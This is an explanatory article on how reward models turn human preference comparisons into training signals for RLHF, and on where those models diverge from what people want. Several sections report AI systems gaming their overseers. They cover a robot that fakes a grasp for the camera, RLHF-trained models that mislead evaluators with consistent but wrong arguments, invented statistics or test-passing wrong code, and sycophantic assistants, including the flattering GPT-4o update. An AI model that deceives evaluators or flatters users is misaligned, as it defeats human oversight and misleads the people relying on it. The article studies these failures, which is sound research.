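# Reward models as approximations of human preference, and their limits in overseeing AI

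## How human comparisons become a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which outputs of an AI system people would prefer. The outputs can be answers to questions, summaries of articles or a few seconds of a robot's movement. To build a reward model, engineers collect preference comparisons, which record which of two outputs a person chose. They fit the network to those choices so that it gives any new output a single score, then train a second AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into one that followed instructions, and it has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

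Safety researchers had a further reason to want a network that predicts human judgements. An AI system in training produces far more behaviour than people can watch. If the network can judge that behaviour in their place, a small amount of human judgement can guide a large amount of training. How far the network can replace people depends on how accurate its predictions are, and on whether they stay accurate once engineers train a system to score well on them.

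### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, such as each joystick move given what is on the screen or each reply given a user's prompt. The policy produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. After enough repetitions, the policy collects a lot of reward. This works very well in video games and board games, where the score or final result already provides the reward.

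Most tasks don't come with a score that a model can be trained on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write one whose high values mean "clean table". Designers can easily write a rough formula, but training then raises the formula's value whether or not the table gets any cleaner. Such a formula is a proxy reward, a measurable score that designers train on in place of the true reward, which is what they want an output to be scored on but usually cannot observe.

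Another option is to demonstrate the task, but nobody can personally demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move. People can still recognise the right behaviour when they see it. The standard example is a backflip by Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward function for the backflip that took two hours to write by hand and multiplied backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and some velocity terms. The robot trained with it did flip, but the researchers judged the result less elegant than the backflip of a version trained on less than an hour of a person's choices between video clips.

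It is impractical for a person to supply the reward directly, because training involves far more experience than a person has time to judge. In the hour the evaluator spent giving feedback, the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and harder tasks need thousands. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude to make training with it practical.

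### Clips, choices and a fitted score

Their solution was to fit a reward model to a small number of human choices and let it do the rest of the scoring. Three processes ran at the same time and fed one another:

1. The policy acted in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. Software picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting behaviour and sent them to a human rater.
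3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a description of the task and a short guide, which told them in general to "select the one in which better things happen". For Hopper, they judged movement to the right first and used height to break ties. They could also press a key for a tie or for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per answer on average. The software recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" cases.

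"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected comparisons between clips instead of marks out of ten because people were much more consistent when comparing. To test whether comparisons were worse training data than scores, the paper also fitted a reward model to exact scores from the simulator for each clip. On the robotics tasks, this did much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

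Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for output A (for a clip, the predicted rewards summed over its length). Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, exp(−1) is 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. If A scores 2 points more, the chance is 88%.

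Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters so that these predictions agree with what raters did. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is

loss = −log P(the output that the rater chose)

added up over all comparisons. Suppose the network puts A ahead by 2 points. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is 2.13. With equal scores the loss would have been 0.69 either way, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than an undecided one, and training pushes hardest on the parameters responsible for it. (Human choices are messier than the formula, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for a flat 10% chance that a rater answers at random.)

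The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, and the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains in terms of identifiability that pairwise data identify only relative rewards. For language models, where raters compare two replies to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Developers fix the zero by convention, for instance by shifting the scores until human-written examples average zero. The size of the gap between two scores reflects how predictably raters choose A over B, which is slightly different from how much better A is.

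### What a few hours of judgement bought

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. Across all the experiments with human raters, the raters spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task and gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

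Surprisingly, with 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the hidden true reward, the learned reward trained slightly better policies than the true reward did. The researchers guessed that the reward model had given credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes learning easier for the policy.

The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved on most of the seven games, but unevenly. In the driving game Enduro, they beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, they failed to clear the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing. The evidence is limited, since each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the robotics tasks.

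The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed, judging the comparisons themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons, getting a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg took 800, and getting the car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic instead of overtaking it took about 1,300.

The cost of human feedback had also fallen to roughly that of computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run required about $25 of computing and five hours of human labour, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the labour further would therefore save little.

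Running the three processes together mattered because a reward model is fitted to behaviour that raters have already compared, and a policy in training keeps moving away from that behaviour. Raters therefore have to keep comparing the policy's new behaviour. In one test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons before training the policy. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced the same volley over and over.

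### The move to language models

The same setup applies to a language model. The prompt is the situation, and the whole reply is the action, which gets one score at the end. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a GPT-style model already fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries. To make the reward model, they copied this model and added a new final layer that outputs one number for a post and summary together. They trained the reward model on raters' choices between pairs of summaries, using the same loss as in 2017, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

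OpenAI then trained the policy against the reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, this took one million episodes. In each episode, the policy wrote one summary and the reward model scored it, which comes to about 15 scored summaries for every human comparison in the dataset.

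The researchers now alternated between collecting comparisons and training, rather than doing both at once as before. About 80 contractors worked through large batches of comparisons, and the researchers retrained on the accumulated data between batches. The slower schedule left time for quality control. In an earlier project, raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the policy had learned to produce such summaries.

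Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The best policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer. When the researchers controlled for length, its figure fell to about 65%.

Summarising is one task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, went on to more or less anything that OpenAI's customers typed. Their InstructGPT models came out of three stages, with a team of about 40 contractors supplying the judgements:

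- On about 13,000 prompts, the training data held replies that contractors had written themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these.
- On 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs of the model. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 of them for the reward model.
- On 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, PPO trained the policy against the reward model.

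The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy it scored had 175 billion, about thirty times as many. The larger reward models the team tried could be unstable in training, and the small one saved a lot of computing.

Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these were the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not broader "human values". OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models had become the default in its service for developers. Because the human-feedback training had used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training on internet text, OpenAI described it as unlocking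 abilities that GPT-3 mostly had already.

### A penalty for moving too far

Neither of these language projects maximised the reward model's score alone. The quantity that the policy maximises in RLHF is usually

expected reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, draw outputs from the trained policy, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. For a sense of scale, suppose someone draws outputs from the starting policy and throws them away until one lands in some chosen set that comes up 1% of the time. That procedure has a divergence of −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

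Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where there is some reason to trust its scores. The second reason addresses the same problem as in Pong, but by discouraging the policy from drifting rather than by collecting fresh comparisons.

The coefficient β sets the length of the leash, and a little algebra shows how strongly. The policy that maximises the objective exactly gives each output a probability proportional to

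(starting probability) × exp(r/β)

Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose two summaries were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. At the exact optimum, the policy would produce it exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4, times as often as the other. Real training only approximates that optimum, but optimisation still amplifies small differences in score, including mistaken ones, into large differences in behaviour. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects or trains for a high proxy reward, and the KL divergence is its usual measure. The final summarisation policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points.

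Rearranging the same formula shows that the reward of an output equals β times the log of (new probability / starting probability), plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the human choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method still assumes that one hidden score per output explains what people choose.

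### Best-of-n

There is an even simpler way to use a reward model, and it involves no training of the policy. Draw n outputs from the starting policy, score them all, and keep the highest. This is best-of-n sampling. Researchers like it because n works as a dial for optimisation pressure, and because its KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking every possible output by its score, as a fraction u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

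| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate against a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rates use the reward model's own scores and come from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which showed that best-of-n can beat a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The paper also showed that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, selection can at most return the better one every time. That gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close to the true value when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is usually the case for a paragraph of text.

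Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so large amounts of optimisation require very many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of 10 nats, a divergence that reinforcement learning had reached in the company's summarisation work. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach it, and more than three million to match the 14 nats of the larger summarisation policy. At small divergences, however, best-of-n gets more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does, so the same divergence can correspond to different amounts of improvement for the two methods.

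### Two assumptions behind scaling it up

People can judge backflips and short summaries, but the larger hope was for a method that would keep working as AI systems took on harder tasks and became better at them than people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's programme for developing such a method. It described reward modelling as a way to separate what a system should achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from the user, and reinforcement learning works out how to reach it. The user only has to judge outcomes and need not know which of a thousand earlier actions led to a good one.

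"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (Leike et al., 2018) rests its programme on two assumptions, the first of which is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." It argues that most humans manage to learn what other people want, and that machine learning has succeeded with other concepts too fuzzy to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. It concedes that networks of the time did badly on inputs unlike their training data and could be fooled by small deliberate changes to an input, but treats these weaknesses as relevant to the assumption without contradicting it. That is fair only if the weaknesses shrink with better models and data, because training a policy against the reward model moves it towards such unfamiliar inputs.

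The second assumption is that, for many tasks worth solving, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier can mean that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If this holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves, and can use trained systems to help evaluate the next ones. Leike and colleagues noted that the assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes. For example, judging whether "yes" is the right answer to a hard question takes as much work as answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

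The experiments of 2017 and 2020 hardly test this second assumption, because raters could take in everything relevant within minutes, whether that was two clips or a Reddit post and two summaries of it. Stiennon and colleagues left tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output to future work. Leike and colleagues warned that their programme was not guaranteed to succeed, and they confined it to one system serving one user. This leaves open whose preferences the comparisons should record.

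## Where a reward model departs from what people want

A person who wants something, such as a correct answer, would judge some outputs to be better than others, given enough time and information. In practice, raters choose within seconds or minutes. Developers collect a limited number of these choices, from particular people about particular prompts, and fit the reward model to them. Its score for an output is therefore an estimate based mostly on other people's hurried choices about other outputs. Several things can go wrong along the way, and fixing one often does nothing for the rest, so it helps to consider each step separately.

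One kind of error can enter at each link, and two can enter at the last:

| Link | Error | Would more comparisons of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| From what a person wants to what they would judge on reflection | Blind-spot error: they lack the information or expertise to recognise what they want | No |
| From judgement on reflection to a choice in seconds | Haste error: they miss a flaw, or fall for a presentation, that they would see through with more time | Random slips average out, shared habits don't |
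| From people's choices to a finite sample | Sampling error: the data cover too few raters, prompts and outputs, or the wrong ones | Only the part that comes from small numbers |
| From the sample to a fitted score | Pooling error: one number per output cannot represent people who disagree | No |
| From the sample to a fitted score | Fitting error: the network generalises wrongly from the outputs in the data to other outputs | Partly |

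Random slips by raters weaken a preference in the data, but a habit that many raters share can reverse it. Suppose 90% of careful raters would choose A over B, and hurried raters press the wrong button one time in five. A still gets 74% of the votes, so the reward model learns a smaller gap but still scores A higher. Now suppose instead that half of the raters simply pick the longer reply, which is B, while the other half choose carefully. A gets 45% of the votes and loses, and collecting more votes from the same mix of raters only makes the wrong result more certain.

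### How far raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had labelled none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. People choosing at random would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Agreement also varies with the kind of question. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% about harmlessness.

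A simple model can estimate how often each rater errs if two raters agree 73% of the time. Suppose every pair has one right choice, and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q = 0.84. Under these assumptions, each rater errs about one time in six, and a majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that the model predicts.

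But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made errors and 84% of people had one taste while 16% had the other. A majority vote would then override the minority's preference without correcting any errors. Agreement rates can't distinguish error from differences in taste, nor can they reveal blind spots, since raters who all miss the same flaw still agree. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's data were labeled by only one contractor, to save money, which left little opportunity to examine these problems more closely.

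Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people whose choices it was not trained on. They divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out raters, against 72.4% on raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of individual contractors. But OpenAI had selected all the raters, so the test provides little evidence about people it would not have hired.

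The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy of 72% may be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how raters' disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. Even a model that perfectly captured the raters' collective preferences could not predict every individual vote. Its accuracy would be 84% if every pair divided raters to the same degree, but 73% if raters chose at random on some pairs and all agreed on the rest.

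Some evidence suggests that many choices are not firmly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI replies and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the reply the person had rejected and labelled it as their choice. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. Many praised the reply they had rejected, sometimes for accuracy it did not have. Participants' choices matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference comparisons, only 56% of the time.

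Nobody swaps choices in real data collection, so 91% is not an error rate. Some participants who had not objected to the swap described it in a questionnaire afterwards, which looks more like indifference in a paid task than a failure to notice. Still, a rater who can argue equally well for either reply probably had no strong reason for choosing one.

### Flaws that raters cannot see

OpenAI reported the classic example of a blind-spot error in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters could not judge depth from a flat image, and neither more time nor more raters would have helped. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

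Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in text and code in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known right answers so they could check people's verdicts against them.

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
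- In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

The team trained the reading model with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models. For programming, where no large set of human judgements existed, the proxy reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

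RLHF raised approval in all three set-ups and barely changed correctness:

| Task and source of the proxy reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
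| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in effort does not explain their mistakes. Their usual checks failed because the outputs had changed. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and some contained invented statistics. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, but often passed every test that an evaluator thought of. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

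This result needs a serious caveat because neither reward model in the reading task ever saw the passage. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports this from a review of the code. It also reports that the policy saw so little of the passage that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. Under those conditions, training can make answers more persuasive but not more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran only the Chatbot Arena set-up, with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem statements were cut off before the end, and they suspected that a tight limit on output length had encouraged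 dense code.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They report that the original team regards the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either, although those judges had other aids. The measurements of people probably still show that three minutes with the passage were not enough to catch well-argued wrong answers. But the experiment is better evidence about reward models that lack the facts than about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly it appears in normal training.

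### Agreement, length and the thumbs-up button

Another group of errors comes from habits that many raters share. The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When users replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27%.

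To test whether human choices were responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used these features to predict the raters' choices. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But the effect was modest, as no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

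The same researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive, each rated the best of 4,096 attempts by another reward model, so these figures don't describe everyday replies.

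Crowd workers without internet access mostly chose the explained correction too, and also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user whose belief was being corrected, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They presumably couldn't tell which reply was true, so this is partly a blind-spot error. Human choices also aren't the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

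Later work weakens the simple story that raters like agreement and models learn to give it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded how far replies in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winning reply was the more validating one, minus the share in which it was the less validating one, in percentage points:

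| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and much of the preference for validation appeared where it was deserved. But Chatbot Arena voters, who judge replies to their own questions, strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. The annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries meant to capture diverse values, slightly disfavoured it. So the size of the bias depends on who is choosing and what their task is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement can do harm later, because if most users in the data are right, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general.

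Users seem to be especially poor at judging models that flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, were more willing to use sycophantic models again, and considered those models less biased.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

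Before release, OpenAI had only faint signs of a problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began to withdraw the update fully, which took about a day. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted having "focused too much on short-term feedback". A click records how a reply feels at that moment, while the harm from bad encouragement comes later. OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed.

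There is less evidence on length, but it supports the same conclusion. In the summarisation work, longer summaries accounted for about five points of the best policy's win rate. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on a reward model of StackExchange upvotes wrote longer replies of lower quality. Raters can easily fall into favouring longer answers, since these often contain more, and checking whether the extra material is correct takes time.

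### Whose choices, and about what

Even if every rater chose wisely, the data would still reflect who the raters were and what they saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this in their data. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from the company's customers, whom it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. More than 96% of the data was in English.

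The instructions given to raters can also make a reward model depart from what people want. When OpenAI's researchers collected training data for InstructGPT, they told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from a different standard than the one the evaluators applied. Raters were also told to reward "epistemic humility", and the researchers suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

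Gaps in the training prompts can also cause errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories. Ouyang and colleagues think the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Adding such questions would probably fix this case, but someone first has to notice that they are missing.

### One score for people who disagree

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference". A standard reward model has the same limitation, because the Bradley-Terry formula it uses assumes that each output has one score for all raters. The formula also assumes that only the difference between two scores affects the odds of a choice, and that the circumstances of the choice don't matter.

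The last assumption is the easiest to reject. Wu cites studies in which changes in wording or display shifted raters' preferences, and in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples for systematic reasons.

The assumption of a common score fails in a more interesting way, even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Take three raters and three replies to the same prompt:

- Rater 1 ranks A over B over C.
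- Rater 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Rater 3 ranks C over A over B.

Reply A beats reply B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The formula predicts a two-to-one vote only when the two scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair splits two to one.

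That tie also depends on each pair being compared equally often. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the best-fitting scores become about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. With the penalty coefficient of 0.05 from the summarisation work, a fully optimised policy that started out equally likely to produce each would produce A about 200 times as often as B.

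Cycles like this may be rare in practice, but people surely often differ in how much they care. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose reply A because they find it slightly more readable, and 40 choose B because they find A insulting. The fitted gap is log(60/40), or 0.41 in favour of A, and it would be the same if the 40 hardly cared. If each member of the majority gains 1 unit from getting A instead of B and each member of the minority loses 10, the average effect of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so B is better on average. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) defines the goal of RLHF as an average of this kind over all users, but that average can't be computed from a 60/40 vote alone.

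Votes may partly reflect how strong preferences are, because people with mild preferences may choose less consistently, as the formula assumes. A rater who prefers A by 1 unit would choose it only 73% of the time, so A would get about 44 votes out of 100 instead of 60, and B would rightly win. But votes barely distinguish between strong preferences, because someone who prefers B by 10 units and someone who prefers it by 1,000 both choose it practically every time.

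Raters can also be inconsistent because a question is hard, but the formula still treats their inconsistency as a sign that the replies are close in quality. If 95% of raters reject a reply with an obvious typo, but only 55% notice and reject one with a subtle error that ruins a proof, the fitted reward gaps are 2.94 for the typo and 0.20 for the error, so the typo lowers the reward almost fifteen times as much.

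Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled fit does in general when raters differ in ways that the data do not record. It ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The reason is fairly short. Assume that the data contain every pair equally often and that each output can have any score. At the best fit, the formula predicts exactly as many wins for each output as the data contain. For an output A, this means

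sum over all X of (share of votes for A against X) = sum over all X of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(X))))

where a comparison of A with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right-hand side grows with r(A), and the list of rivals X is the same for every output. So an output with more wins must have a higher score.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so it averages 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 70%. B scores highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B.

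That isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because the two raters in the minority put A last, and the Borda count gives that some weight as a crude stand-in for strength of feeling. The drawback is that the order of A and B depends on which other replies were in the comparison set, and for a language model these are usually whatever the starting policy produced. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that different groups can adapt to their own preferences. They also doubt that any system can satisfy everyone at once, and separate models would not settle what to do when one group's model affects another group.

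### What the network has to guess

Even if one score per output were enough, a dataset could not determine it directly. If two replies' scores differ by 0.1, 52.5% of raters choose the higher-scoring one. To distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), developers would need about 1,600 votes on that pair. They usually have one, so the network has to estimate the difference from other pairs that look similar.

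The data can also contain less information than the number of comparisons suggests. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons, but these all come from one person reading one set of replies. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all rankings together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning it memorised its examples and got worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking as a group.

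With so little data per output, a reward model relies heavily on features that recur across many pairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as a lossy compression of what people care about, which keeps easily measured traits such as length, formatting and deference but can give the same score to very different replies, such as a valid proof and an invented one. The feature analysis of HH-RLHF is consistent with this. Its 23 features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that the large model relied on the same features, but it gives little sign that the model captured quality more deeply.

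More direct evidence comes from Wu, who trained two types of reward model on HH-RLHF after deliberately swapping the winner and loser in some of the comparisons. With clean data, scores correlated weakly with length (0.16). With half of the labels swapped at random, which leaves nothing to learn about preferences, the correlation rose to 0.39. Without usable information about quality, a network tended to score replies by length rather than at random.

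The damage from wrong labels depends more on which ones are wrong than on how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, most of the signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters are plausibly most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so real errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones. Standard tests are slow to show such damage. Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

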